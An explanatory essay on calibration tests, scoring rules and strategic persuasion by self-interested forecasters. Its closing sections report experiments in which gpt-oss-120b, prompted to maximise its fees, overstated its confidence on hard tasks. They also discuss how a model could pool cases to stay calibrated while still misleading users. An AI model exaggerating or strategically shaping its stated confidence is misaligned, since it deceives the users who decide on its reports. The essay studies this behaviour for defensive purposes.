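He should keep a record for each combination of forecasts rather than average the numbers. When both advisers say 60%, the average is 60%, which is 8 points too low. DeGroot and Fienberg warn that the average of two calibrated forecasters' predictions need not be calibrated.

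### Correcting a forecaster from her own record

A receiver who has only one forecaster can at least correct her numbers. With hindsight, he can replace each number with how often the event happened when she gave it. The corrected forecasts have a calibration score of zero and the same refinement score as hers, so the Brier score improves by exactly her calibration score. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, and they show how to do it without hindsight.

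Each time the forecaster announces a number, the receiver looks up the earlier times she announced it and forecasts how often the event happened on those occasions. The first time she uses a number, he can forecast anything. In an example from Hart's 2024 slides, it rains every other day, and the forecaster says "80%" before wet days and "40%" before dry ones. Her Brier score is 0.10, all of it due to calibration error. From the third day on, the receiver's corrected forecasts are 100% before wet days and 0% before dry ones, so they are always right.

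The method works because working from past frequencies costs very little compared with hindsight. Suppose she has used a number n times, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ. Let mᵢ be the average of the first i outcomes. Foster and Hart use this identity:

sum of (xᵢ − mₙ)² = sum of (1 − 1/i) × (xᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)²

The left side is the total squared error of someone who knew the final frequency all along. Without the factor (1 − 1/i), the right side would be the total squared error of the receiver, who knows only the frequency so far. The two errors therefore differ by at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows as fast as the logarithm of n. For an adviser who uses two numbers, the receiver's Brier score exceeds her refinement score by less than 0.015 after 1,000 periods and by at most about 0.002 after 10,000. These bounds hold for any sequence of outcomes, even if the frequencies drift or an opponent chooses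 the outcomes.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method as a standard learning problem. The receiver runs a separate learning algorithm for each number the forecaster uses, and each algorithm tries to match the best constant forecast for the periods in which that number was given. The paper proves that for the Brier score no method can beat the logarithmic growth in general. With several forecasters, a receiver can match the refinement score of the best one, and the extra error grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. Tracking every combination of forecasts takes much more data, but it can beat the best single forecaster, as it does with the two pooling advisers.

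None of this recovers the information an adviser has pooled, because her calibration score is already zero, which leaves nothing to correct. Foster and Hart show that no method can guarantee a Brier score below the forecaster's refinement score. For example, if the event happens every time, her refinement score is zero, and no Brier score can be lower. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the same distinction in different terms, saying that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't improve resolution.

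Correcting an adviser's forecasts does stop her from profiting from a tolerance. In the earlier example, the adviser used a tolerance of 0.05 to say "60%" about periods in which the asset paid only 54.3% of the time. A buyer who corrected her forecasts would learn to read that "60%" as 54% and stop buying. The adviser would have to go back to a "60%" that was true on average, but she would still sell in three quarters of periods.

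### Checking only the decisions

A receiver with a short record may not have enough forecasts of each number to check them separately. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) use a less demanding standard in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, which groups forecasts by the action the receiver takes. Forecasts are decision-calibrated if, for each action, the average forecast in the periods when he takes it equals the frequency of the event in those periods. The asset buyer has only two groups to check, the periods when he bought and the periods when he didn't, even if the adviser never repeats a number.

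Tang and colleagues prove that this is enough to protect him from regret. If he follows decision-calibrated forecasts, he could not have earned more by replacing one action with another every time he chose the first. If the forecasts are only approximately decision-calibrated, his regret is at most proportional to the error.

The test protects only the receivers whose decisions went into it. Suppose that when the true probability is 80%, an adviser says "70%" or "90%" at random, each half the time. The buyer whose price is 0.60 purchases every time, and the forecasts he hears average 80%, so the adviser passes. A buyer whose price is 0.85 would purchase only when he heard "90%" and would lose an average of 0.05 per purchase. Checking his purchases separately would catch the problem.

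Decision calibration restricts a persuasive adviser as much as full calibration does. With a single buyer, we can replace all the forecasts that lead to a purchase with their average, and do the same for the rest. The new forecasts are fully calibrated and the buyer acts as he did before, so the adviser can sell in at most 75% of periods under either standard.

Tang and colleagues designed their method to help the sender use past data to find the decision-calibrated forecasts that serve her best. With a single receiver, she does nearly as well as a persuader who knows all the underlying probabilities and chooses from the same class of forecasts. The amount of data she needs doesn't grow with the number of situations she might face. They have public-spirited senders in mind, such as a utility that forecasts strain on the grid so that customers will save energy, but a sender on commission could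 use the same method.

### What coarse forecasts cost in practice

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy real forecasts lose when they become coarser. Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The study covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

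They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. Seven bins correspond to the verbal scale that US intelligence analysts have used, from "remote" to "almost certain". Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is likely. These are the average increases in the Brier score:

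| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding a forecast does little harm to its accuracy when the detail removed is mostly noise. The superforecasters, who were the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy from rounding. By the estimate in the study's 2017 preprint, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

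The largest percentages partly reflect easy questions. If a forecaster says "2%" and the event doesn't happen, her squared error is 0.0004. Moving that forecast to 25% makes the error more than 150 times as large, although both forecasts rated the event unlikely. The medians are more reliable because these extreme cases affect them less. For superforecasters they are 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%, which are still large losses.

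Rounding to the middle of a bin also damages calibration, so these figures don't measure lost refinement alone. A sender who pools would instead announce the true average of each group. Friedman and colleagues also tried a method closer to pooling, replacing forecasts with the average forecast in each bin, and report that their findings held.

We can't learn from the study how much a receiver loses when the sender has a stake, because these forecasters had no commission to earn and the rounding merged only forecasts that were close together. The adviser merges cases that are far apart. Rounding her honest forecasts of 80% and 20% to the middle of two bins would change them to 75% and 25% and raise her Brier score by less than 2%. Her pooled forecasts of 60% and 20% also use only two numbers, but they raise her score by 37.5%.

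## Changing the receiver's response or the forecaster's pay

A calibration test can't stop the adviser from pooling cases, and the buyer can't recover the lost information by correcting her numbers. He can instead drop the test and learn from results which action to take after each forecast, or he can change her pay.

### Learning from results

A receiver can learn from results without knowing what the forecasts mean. For each forecast, he keeps a running total of what each action would have earned him in the periods when the forecaster announced that forecast, and he usually takes the action with the highest total. A learning method is mean-based if it almost never picks an action whose total is far below another's. In Jain and Perchet's definition, if an action's total is more than γT below another's in a game of T periods, the receiver chooses that action with probability at most γ, where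 γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Several standard learning algorithms are mean-based.

Jain and Perchet prove that the sender can still guarantee at least her persuasion value against such a receiver. She uses the same pooled forecasts as before, but with slightly fewer bad cases so that he isn't indifferent. The buyer's total for purchases after "60%" then keeps rising, and the adviser sells in almost 75% of periods.

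She can sometimes do better than that. In Jain and Perchet's example, the event follows the same 80/20 rule as the asset, but the receiver has four actions:

| Receiver's action | Best for him when the chance is | His payoff if the event happens / doesn't | Sender's payoff if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bet against | Up to 25% | 0 / 8 | 2 / 2 |
| Mild bet against | 25% to 50% | 3 / 7 | 4 / 0 |
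| Mild bet on | 50% to 75% | 7 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| Strong bet on | Above 75% | 8 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

If the receiver takes calibrated forecasts at face value, the sender can average at most 2. When he bets mildly against the event, she earns 4 if it happens, but he makes that bet only when the event's chance is 50% or less, so she averages at most 2 from it. She also averages at most 2 from a mild bet on the event. Honest forecasts already earn her 2, so that is her persuasion value.

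Against a mean-based learner, she uses two forecasts, "low" and "high". In the first half of the game she says "low" when the chance is 20% and "high" when it is 80%. In the second half she swaps them. Suppose the game lasts 4,400 periods. After the first half, she has said "low" about 1,100 times, and the event has followed 220 times. She then says "low" in 80% cases. After 100 more of these, the event has followed "low" 300 times out of 1,200, or 25%, and the receiver switches from the strong bet against to the mild one. He then stays with it, because the overall frequency after "low" reaches 50% only at the very end. The same happens in reverse after "high":

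| Stage | Periods | True chance after "low" | His bet after "low" | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2,200 | 20% | Strong, against | 2 | 6.4 |
| Start of second half | 200 | 80% | Strong, against | 2 | 1.6 |
| Rest of second half | 2,000 | 80% | Mild, against | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The sender averages 34/11, or about 3.09, in the second half and 28/11, or about 2.55, overall. The receiver averages 5.0, the same as he would have earned with no forecasts. Honest forecasts would have earned him 6.4.

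The receiver still has no regret, because by the end the event has followed each forecast half the time, and no single action would have earned him more than 5.0. A calibration test would have protected him better. If the forecaster had announced "20%" instead of "low" and "80%" instead of "high", the calibration error would have passed 0.1 a fifth of the way through the second half and ended at 0.3.

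### Learners that resist the swap

The receiver could have noticed the swap by also keeping track of his own choices. In the 1,000 periods when he heard "low" and made a mild bet against the event, the event happened about 800 times. If he had made a strong bet on it each time, he would have averaged 6.4 over those periods instead of 3.8. A learner has no swap regret if, in the long run, he could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time he took it after a given forecast.

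Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that in a related class of games without forecasts, a player facing a learner with no swap regret can't earn more in the long run than she would by committing to a strategy in advance. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, extended this to persuasion. They treat the sender's forecast and the learner's chosen action as one message. If the learner has no swap regret, his action is close to the best response to that message, so the sender can't earn much more than she could in a one-off persuasion problem with a fully rational receiver. This holds even if she knows his algorithm and changes her strategy over time.

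Lin and Chen also show that if the learner's average swap regret is δ, the sender can exceed her persuasion value by at most an amount proportional to δ, but can fall short of it by an amount proportional to √δ. Known algorithms make δ shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

A buyer who only chooses whether to buy doesn't need a special algorithm. Deng and colleagues show that with two actions, ordinary no-regret learning already rules out swap regret, because replacing every purchase with staying out is the same as always staying out. In the asset example, a buyer with no regret doesn't lose money on average, since he could have earned zero by never buying. Averaged over all periods, his purchases in 80% cases earn him at most 0.10. Each purchase in a 20% case loses 0.40, so he can make these losing purchases in at most a quarter of periods. The adviser therefore can't sell in more than 75%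 of periods, the same limit as under a calibration test.

So a good learner stops the sender from earning more than her persuasion value, but he doesn't make her honest. Even this protection may take a long time, since *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the sender's advantage can fade very slowly. Lin and Chen's result also requires that the receiver has no private information. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) adds that a third player can still manipulate two learners jointly when each has no swap regret. In its example, each learner wants to match the third player's move, and she wants the two learners to disagree with each other.

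The receiver may not have a much better way to learn, since *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) reports that no other algorithm does at least as well in the long run against every opponent and better against some. Jain and Perchet leave open how much a sender can earn against no-regret learners in general, and which tests, if any, would make honest forecasting her best strategy.

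### Paying for accuracy

The buyer can instead charge the adviser for inaccurate forecasts. Suppose she still earns a commission of 1 per sale but pays b times her squared error in each period, which is a proper scoring rule. Announcing f when her honest forecast is p then costs her an extra b(f − p)² on average. If she says "60%" when her honest forecast is 20%, she gains 1 and loses 0.16b, so she will be honest if b is at least 1/0.16 = 6.25.

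A weight of 6.25 is enough only because her honest forecast in the bad cases is so far below the buyer's threshold. If her honest forecast were 59%, saying "60%" would still earn her a full commission but cost her only 0.0001b on average, so the weight b would have to be at least 10,000. An honest 80% forecast would then cost her 400 commissions if the asset paid and 6,400 if it didn't. The buyer could return the average charge as a flat fee, but few advisers could bear swings of that size.

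It also takes a large weight, at least 100, to deter an adviser who knows only the overall average of 50%. At a weight of 6.25, she would gain by saying "60%" every time, and the buyer would lose 0.10 per period on his purchases.

Fortunately, the lies that are hardest to deter do the least harm, since a buyer who pays 0.60 for an asset with a 59% chance loses only 0.01. To see how the two effects combine, suppose that the adviser's honest forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Honest advice would then be worth 0.08 per period to the buyer. She says "60%" whenever her honest forecast is less than 1/√b below it, which costs him 1/(2b) on average:

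| Weight b | Honest forecasts she raises to "60%" | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 20% to 60% | 0 |
| 25 | 40% to 60% | 0.060 |
| 100 | 50% to 60% | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 59% to 60% | 0.080 |

A weight of 25 preserves three quarters of the value of honest advice, and one of 100 preserves almost all of it.

These figures assume that the adviser cares only about her average payment in each period. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a forecaster who prefers earlier payments may misreport under a proper score, because discounting can make one outcome count more than the other. If she valued the charge for a failure at 90% of its amount because it came later, her best report would be p/(p + 0.9(1 − p)), so she would report 81.6% when she believed 80%. Risk aversion also distorts reports, and its effect is greater when the weights are large.

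### Raising the bar

The buyer can get all the value of honest advice from a moderate weight if he stops taking the forecasts at face value. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a forecaster who is scored for accuracy and also gains if the receiver approves an action. Their main example is an AI agent that reports its confidence to get permission to act. They show that the receiver should raise his threshold for approval until the marginal forecaster would lose exactly as much by reaching it as she would gain from approval.

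In the asset example, the marginal adviser has an honest forecast of 60%. Raising it to r costs her b(r − 0.6)², and a sale is worth 1, so the bar should be:

0.6 + 1/√b

With a weight of 25, the bar is 80%. An adviser who believes 60% breaks even by saying "80%", because the expected penalty of 25 × 0.04 = 1 equals her gain from the sale. At a belief of 59% the penalty would be 1.10, so she tells the truth and makes no sale. She says "80%" whenever her belief is between 60% and 80%, and reports honestly above that. The buyer therefore buys in exactly the right cases, however the adviser's honest forecasts are distributed. The lowest weight that works is again 6.25, which puts the bar at 100%.

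Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a gradual rule works just as well as one that jumps from never buying to always buying at the bar, provided the gradual rule is steep enough. At a weight of 25, the buyer's chance of buying could rise in a straight line from zero at a forecast of 70% to certainty at 80%. If the slope is slightly too gentle, his loss is tiny, because it grows with the cube of the shortfall.

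The forecasts become misleading. With evenly spread cases, the average honest forecast behind "80%" is 70%, so another buyer who believed the "80%" and paid 0.75 would lose 0.05 per purchase. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a receiver can't avoid this by choosing a gentler rule. If the buyer bought with a probability equal to the forecast, then at a weight of 25 the adviser would add the same 2 points to nearly every forecast, and anyone could subtract them. But the buyer would often buy bad assets and miss good ones. Any rule that perfectly separates good cases from bad ones gives the adviser a reason to misreport.

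He also has to know how much a sale is worth to her, and he has to commit to the bar in advance. If her commission were 2 but he set the bar at 80% because he thought it was 1, she would say "80%" whenever her honest forecast was above about 52%.

### Cancelling the commission

A buyer who knows the adviser's commission can cancel it directly. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The local weather forecaster gets a small kickback if she chooses the hall, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule:

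payment = proper score − what the forecaster gains from the decision taken

Deducting the forecaster's gain from the decision from her payment cancels that gain, leaving only the proper score. For the adviser, this means paying her a score for accuracy and deducting 1 for each sale. Even a very small weight on the score then makes honesty her best choice, including when her honest forecast is 59%. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for a forecaster with a known stake has this form.

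The buyer doesn't need to reveal his price in advance. He can announce the score and promise to deduct from her pay whatever she gains from his eventual decision. Keeping the price secret without making the deduction would reduce her incentive to exaggerate but not remove it, because she could still guess the price.

Getting the forecaster to accept the deal is harder. If the buyer takes away every commission and gives her only a small payment for accuracy, she may prefer not to forecast. Boutilier looks for rules that leave her at least as well off as she would be under any decision the buyer might take without her. The cheapest such rule pays her 1 in each period when he doesn't buy, so she earns 1 in every period. This makes her indifferent between all forecasts, so he should add a small payment for accuracy.

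With honest forecasts, the receiver stays out half the time, so the rule costs half a commission per period. If the commission really were 1 in the same units as the asset's price, the rule would cost 0.50 per period, five times his gain of 0.10 from honest advice. If the commission is 0.03, which is 5% of the asset's price, the rule costs only 0.015.

He will often know her stake only roughly. Boutilier shows that if he knows each of her possible gains to within δ, she can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if he uses the same point in each range, such as the lower end. Suppose the commission is between 1 and 1.2, and he deducts 1. If it is really 1.2, a sale is still worth 0.2 to her. With a score of weight 20, she says "60%" when her honest forecast is between 50% and 60%. Without the deduction, that range would start at about 36%. If he deducts 1.2 and the commission is really 1, a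 sale costs her 0.2, and she understates forecasts between 60% and 70% to prevent it.

Boutilier also points out that misreporting matters only if it changes the decision, so the penalty should be concentrated near the points where the receiver's decision changes. Giving the adviser a share of the buyer's profit and loss does this. If her commission is 0.03 and she takes 7.5% of the profit or loss on every purchase, a sale in a 20% case costs her 0.075 × 0.40 = 0.03 on average, which cancels her commission. To deter her from making a sale in a 59% case, she would have to take three times the buyer's profit or loss on each purchase, gaining 1.20 if the asset paid and losing 1.80 if it didn't. That is a very large bet for a commission of 0.03, but much smaller than the charges of 12 and 192 that the squared-error score would require.

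### A forecaster who wants to seem able

Some forecasters don't care what the receiver does with a particular forecast, but want the receiver to think they are good at forecasting. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, consider a politician who wants to hire an election forecaster for a future campaign. She watches a forecaster's predictions during the current election and then sees who wins. The forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad, and wants to be hired either way. Both kinds receive a series of private signals about the likely winner, but a good forecaster's signals are more accurate.

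If the politician could see the forecaster's signals, she would look at how consistent they were as well as how often they were right, because more accurate signals agree with each other more often. But she sees only his reports, and a bad forecaster can easily report the same thing every time. Deb and colleagues prove that the best rule without randomisation ignores consistency. Under this rule, she picks one date, asks him who will win, and hires him if he is right. He has no reason to lie, because he is most likely to be hired if he names the candidate he thinks is ahead.

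The date matters because a bad forecaster eventually catches up. Suppose the good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time and the bad one's 60% of the time, and the election always goes to the candidate who is truly ahead. If they predict by majority vote of their signals, their chances of being right are:

| Signals received | Good forecaster | Bad forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
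| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 25 points |
| 99 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

She should ask after about five signals. Even then, one correct prediction raises the chance that he is good from 50% to only 58%. This is a weak test, but no other rule without randomisation does better. Deb and colleagues show that she doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, and that over a long campaign she could do somewhat better by randomising.

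This approach wouldn't solve the buyer's problem. It gives a forecaster a reason to be honest while he is trying to get hired, but an adviser who has passed the test and now earns commissions still has the same reason to pool.

### Opposed advisers

The buyer could also consult a second adviser with the opposite interest, such as one who earns a commission whenever the buyer turns the asset down. Suppose both advisers know which cases are good, and the buyer keeps a long enough record to learn how often the asset pays after each combination of forecasts.

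Over 1,000 periods, the first adviser says "60%" in 500 good cases and 250 bad ones, and the buyer buys in all 750. The second adviser can stop most of these sales by singling out just 25 of the good cases. In the other 725, the asset pays about 430 times, or 59.3%, so the buyer no longer buys. The first adviser can respond by singling out more of the good cases, and the second can respond in turn. Whenever a group contains both good and bad cases, the second adviser gains by splitting it if the buyer would buy the whole group, and the first gains by splitting it if the buyer would decline it. This ends only when every good case is separate from every bad one, which gives the buyer as much information as honest forecasts would.

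He gets all this without paying for it, but only if the second adviser knows as much as the first and the two don't collude. Advisers who share the same interest help much less. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that if all of them exaggerate by the same amount, their forecasts look like honest forecasts of a better asset. Their forecasts would still bunch at the bar, which can reveal the exaggeration but doesn't stop it. Boutilier considers paying a series of experts with a stake in the decision, each of whom revises the previous forecast, and finds that the subsidy generally has to grow in proportion to the number of experts.

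If there is no natural opponent, the receiver can create one. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) describes a scheme in which two AI auditors give assertions to a judge. The first loses points if the judge's final decision differs from the one its own assertions led to. The second gains points only if it changes the decision and the first can't change it back.

### Removing the stake

Replacing the commission with a flat fee is often the simplest remedy. Lovén and Tarkoma consider four remedies and find that only removing the forecaster's stake restores honesty through her own incentives. A commission is easier to remove than the stake in their model, where the forecaster values the approval itself and the receiver can remove her stake only by ignoring her reports.

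If the commission is 0.03, an adviser who pools earns 0.0225 per period. The buyer could pay her that much as a flat fee and still keep more than three quarters of his 0.10 gain from honest advice. He wouldn't need to estimate how strongly she is tempted in each case, as he would with a score.

A flat fee gives her no reason to lie, but no reason to do any research either. The buyer can fix this by adding a small payment based on an accuracy score. At a weight of 0.1, honest forecasts of 80% and 20% would earn her 0.009 more per period than always saying "50%", so she would do the research if it cost her less than that. But a payment this small protects him only if she no longer has a stake in the sale. If the seller were still secretly paying her 0.03 per sale, saying "60%" in a 20% case would cost her only 0.016, and she would go back to misleading him.

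## Judging the stated confidence of an AI adviser

A buyer who knows that an adviser earns a commission can offer a flat fee instead. An AI adviser's stake may be harder to find, because nobody pays the model itself. The company that runs it may charge for each task users hand over, or earn more the longer they stay, and it can instruct or train the model to encourage either.

A stake can also arise without anyone planning it. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people prefer confident answers, this training rewards confidence even in wrong answers. It isn't clear how much this harms calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a small model for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 exam questions, its calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance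 could easily explain. The training was short, and Sahoo measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, not the confidence it would state to a user.

There is stronger evidence about models that have an explicit reason to exaggerate.

### The delegation game

Arghal and colleagues model a user who faces a series of tasks, such as features to add to a piece of software. Each completed task is worth 1 to him. He can do a task himself, which always works but takes effort he values at 0.50, or he can pay an AI agent 0.10 to try. If the agent succeeds with probability p, he expects to gain p − 0.10 by delegating and 0.50 by doing the work himself, so he should delegate when p is at least 60%, the same threshold as the asset buyer's.

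Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The agent knows which it is and reports "85%" or "15%". An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most fees over two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, so 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent but only 20% for a less able one. The user doesn't know which kind of agent he has, but he updates his beliefs after each report and, if he delegates, after seeing the outcome.

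Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of this game. If every agent reported honestly and the user knew it, he would delegate whenever he heard "85%". He would attribute a failure to bad luck, because even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore say "85%", collect the fee and keep its reputation.

Once the user expects some bluffing, a failure can end his trust in the agent, so how often the agent bluffs depends on how much it values the next fee. Let δ be the weight it puts on the current round and 1 − δ the weight on the next. Suppose one failure would end the user's trust but a success would preserve it. Bluffing on a hard task gains the agent δ times the fee now, but with probability 0.85 it fails and loses (1 − δ) times the fee in the next round. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile if δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only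 some of its hard tasks. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on all of them however patient it is.

Arghal and colleagues also find that an agent may understate its confidence to protect its reputation. If the agent reports low confidence and the user does the task himself, he never finds out whether the agent would have failed. In equilibrium, agents understate their confidence only if the user thinks that fewer than half of them are honest.

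The user in this game sees at most two outcomes, too few for a useful calibration test. A user with a long record could run one, and that difference matters for interpreting the experiment.

### What the model did

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's role. They included the model's true chance of success on each task in the prompt, so poor self-knowledge can't explain a false report. They also told the model that it was "STRATEGIC" and should maximise its total payoff. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current round to create 100 situations, and ran each one 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one.

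The model gave "85%" as its confidence for 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations. Where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed 72% of the time. Its payoff estimates may explain the shortfall. Where the user was certain to delegate after hearing "85%", the model estimated the chance at only 68% on average.

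The prompt's wording made a large difference. The 56% comes from a version that asked the model to work out its expected payoffs before reporting. When the prompt asked only for the report, the model bluffed on 83% of hard tasks. The experiment is good evidence that this model will exaggerate when a prompt gives it a reason to, but the exact rate is a poor guide to other prompts or models. The experiment also doesn't show that a model would, without instructions, adopt a goal that gives it a reason to exaggerate.

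A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to judge its own chance of being right. It answered each question once in the game and once with no mention of the game. These are the results from 1,088 such pairs:

| | Outside the game | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
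| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the answers got worse. The fall from 0.285 to 0.139 is less ambiguous and matters more to a user, who could learn to subtract 19 points from every forecast, but that wouldn't help in telling right answers from wrong ones. In the game, 56% of the model's reports were exactly 100%.

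Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much the behaviour in the first experiment would harm a user. They define the gains from delegation as how much better off the user is with an honest agent than with none. A user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of those gains. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how the model bluffed could not recover that part. The user could avoid the other 29% by allowing for the bluffing.

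These figures average over many possible mixes of honest and strategic agents, and they assume that strategic agents always claim "85%" in the second round, which the experiment didn't test. The loss also depends heavily on how many agents are able. If all agents were strategic and fewer than 64% of them were able, a trusting user would be better off with no agent.

### Overclaiming and pooling

A calibration test would catch this behaviour. Suppose the model faced 1,000 tasks, half of them hard, and bluffed at the rates in the first experiment:

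| Report | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 492 | 280 | 460 | 60% |
| 15% | 8 | 220 | 40 | 18% |

The "85%" reports are 25 points too high. By the two-standard-error rule, the user would need about eight such reports before a gap that large looked suspicious. If only a fifth of the tasks were hard, the expected share given in the model's prompt, the success rate would be 76% and the user would need about 67 reports.

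The experiment let the model report only its two most extreme honest forecasts, so it could not have pooled cases and stayed calibrated. If it could have reported "60%" for the same 772 tasks, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated. The user would still have delegated the same tasks and lost the same 0.125 per task, which is the full value that honest reports would have had for him. The match with 60% is a coincidence, but it shows how small a change would turn overclaiming that a user can detect into pooling that he can't.

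There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI model pools cases to stay calibrated. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. A sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who tries to guess the number. The sender wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount, such as 0.12. If both sides reason strategically, economic theory predicts vague messages. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". With a bias of 0.01, it has seven.

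None of the eight models tested was vague without prompting. The models typically added the bias to the true number and stated the total, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true number. When a prompt told them how many intervals to use, the four reasoning models often stated the correct ones, in up to 99% of messages for the best of them, while the other four models almost never did.

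This is weak evidence that models won't pool, because vagueness didn't benefit the sender in this experiment. The receiver learned from the data how to interpret each message, so the sender did better with a precise message than with a vague one. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited the sender.

Other experiments suggest that models can learn to withhold information selectively. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model to change another model's opinion, and it became significantly more successful. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a game-solving algorithm to choose the prompts for models playing roles such as a professor who writes recommendation letters and an employer who reads them. The models reproduced the classic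 results on persuasion, but the algorithm found the strategy, and the setup assumed that the sender was committed to it. Neither experiment required the sender to pass a calibration test.

The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could tell a model the true chance for each case of the asset, let it announce any number, reward it for each sale and penalise it for failing a calibration test. A model that settled on the adviser's mixture of "60%" and "20%" would be pooling.

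### What training rewards encourage

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the result depends on what they reward. When they train models to reason, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so the model isn't penalized for guessing and sounding certain.

A developer might instead reward low calibration error, but a model that gets 70% of questions right could then get the maximum reward by giving 70% confidence for every answer.

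A proper score prevents this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score in this formula, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The reward is highest when q = p, and it then rises with p, so the model also gains by finding better answers. Suppose half of the questions have a 90% chance of a correct answer and half have a 50% chance. A model that states these probabilities honestly earns an average of 0.53. A model that says "70%" every time is just as well calibrated but earns 0.49.

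*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users with different risk tolerances. In the asset example, if buyers' prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each buys when the forecast is above his price, the reward is exactly twice their average profit. A model trained this way is therefore rewarded for the profits of all these buyers, whereas the adviser's commission does not depend on whether they profit.

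Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table shows some of their results, plus a last row calculated for comparison. The ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Ranking | Brier score |
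|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only for correct answers | 0.37 | 50% | 0.37 |
| Simple probe of that model's internal state | 0.10 | 55% | 0.24 |
| Probability that model gave to the words of its answer | 0.36 | 72% | 0.36 |
| Separate model trained to judge its answers | 0.07 | 66% | 0.22 |
| Model trained with the Brier reward | 0.03 | 69% | 0.21 |
| Always saying "63%" | 0 | 50% | 0.23 |

The model trained only for correct answers was right 63% of the time, and its scores are what we would expect if its stated confidence were almost always 100%. Nobody gave it a stake in a user's decision, so overconfidence alone isn't evidence that an adviser has a stake.

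The probe's confidence looks fairly well calibrated but hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of the answer's words are very poorly calibrated, but they are the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and a user could correct them using past results. Training with the Brier reward did well on both measures, although the resulting Brier score is only about 0.02 better than the score from always stating 63%. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the model no longer being overconfident.

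The improvement also carried over only partly to new material. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the Brier reward had an average calibration error of 0.21, which was less than half the error of the model trained only for correct answers but seven times its own error on the original kind of question.

Other recent methods use the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts it to fine-tune a model on the words it uses to state its confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also draws on confidence expressed during the model's reasoning.

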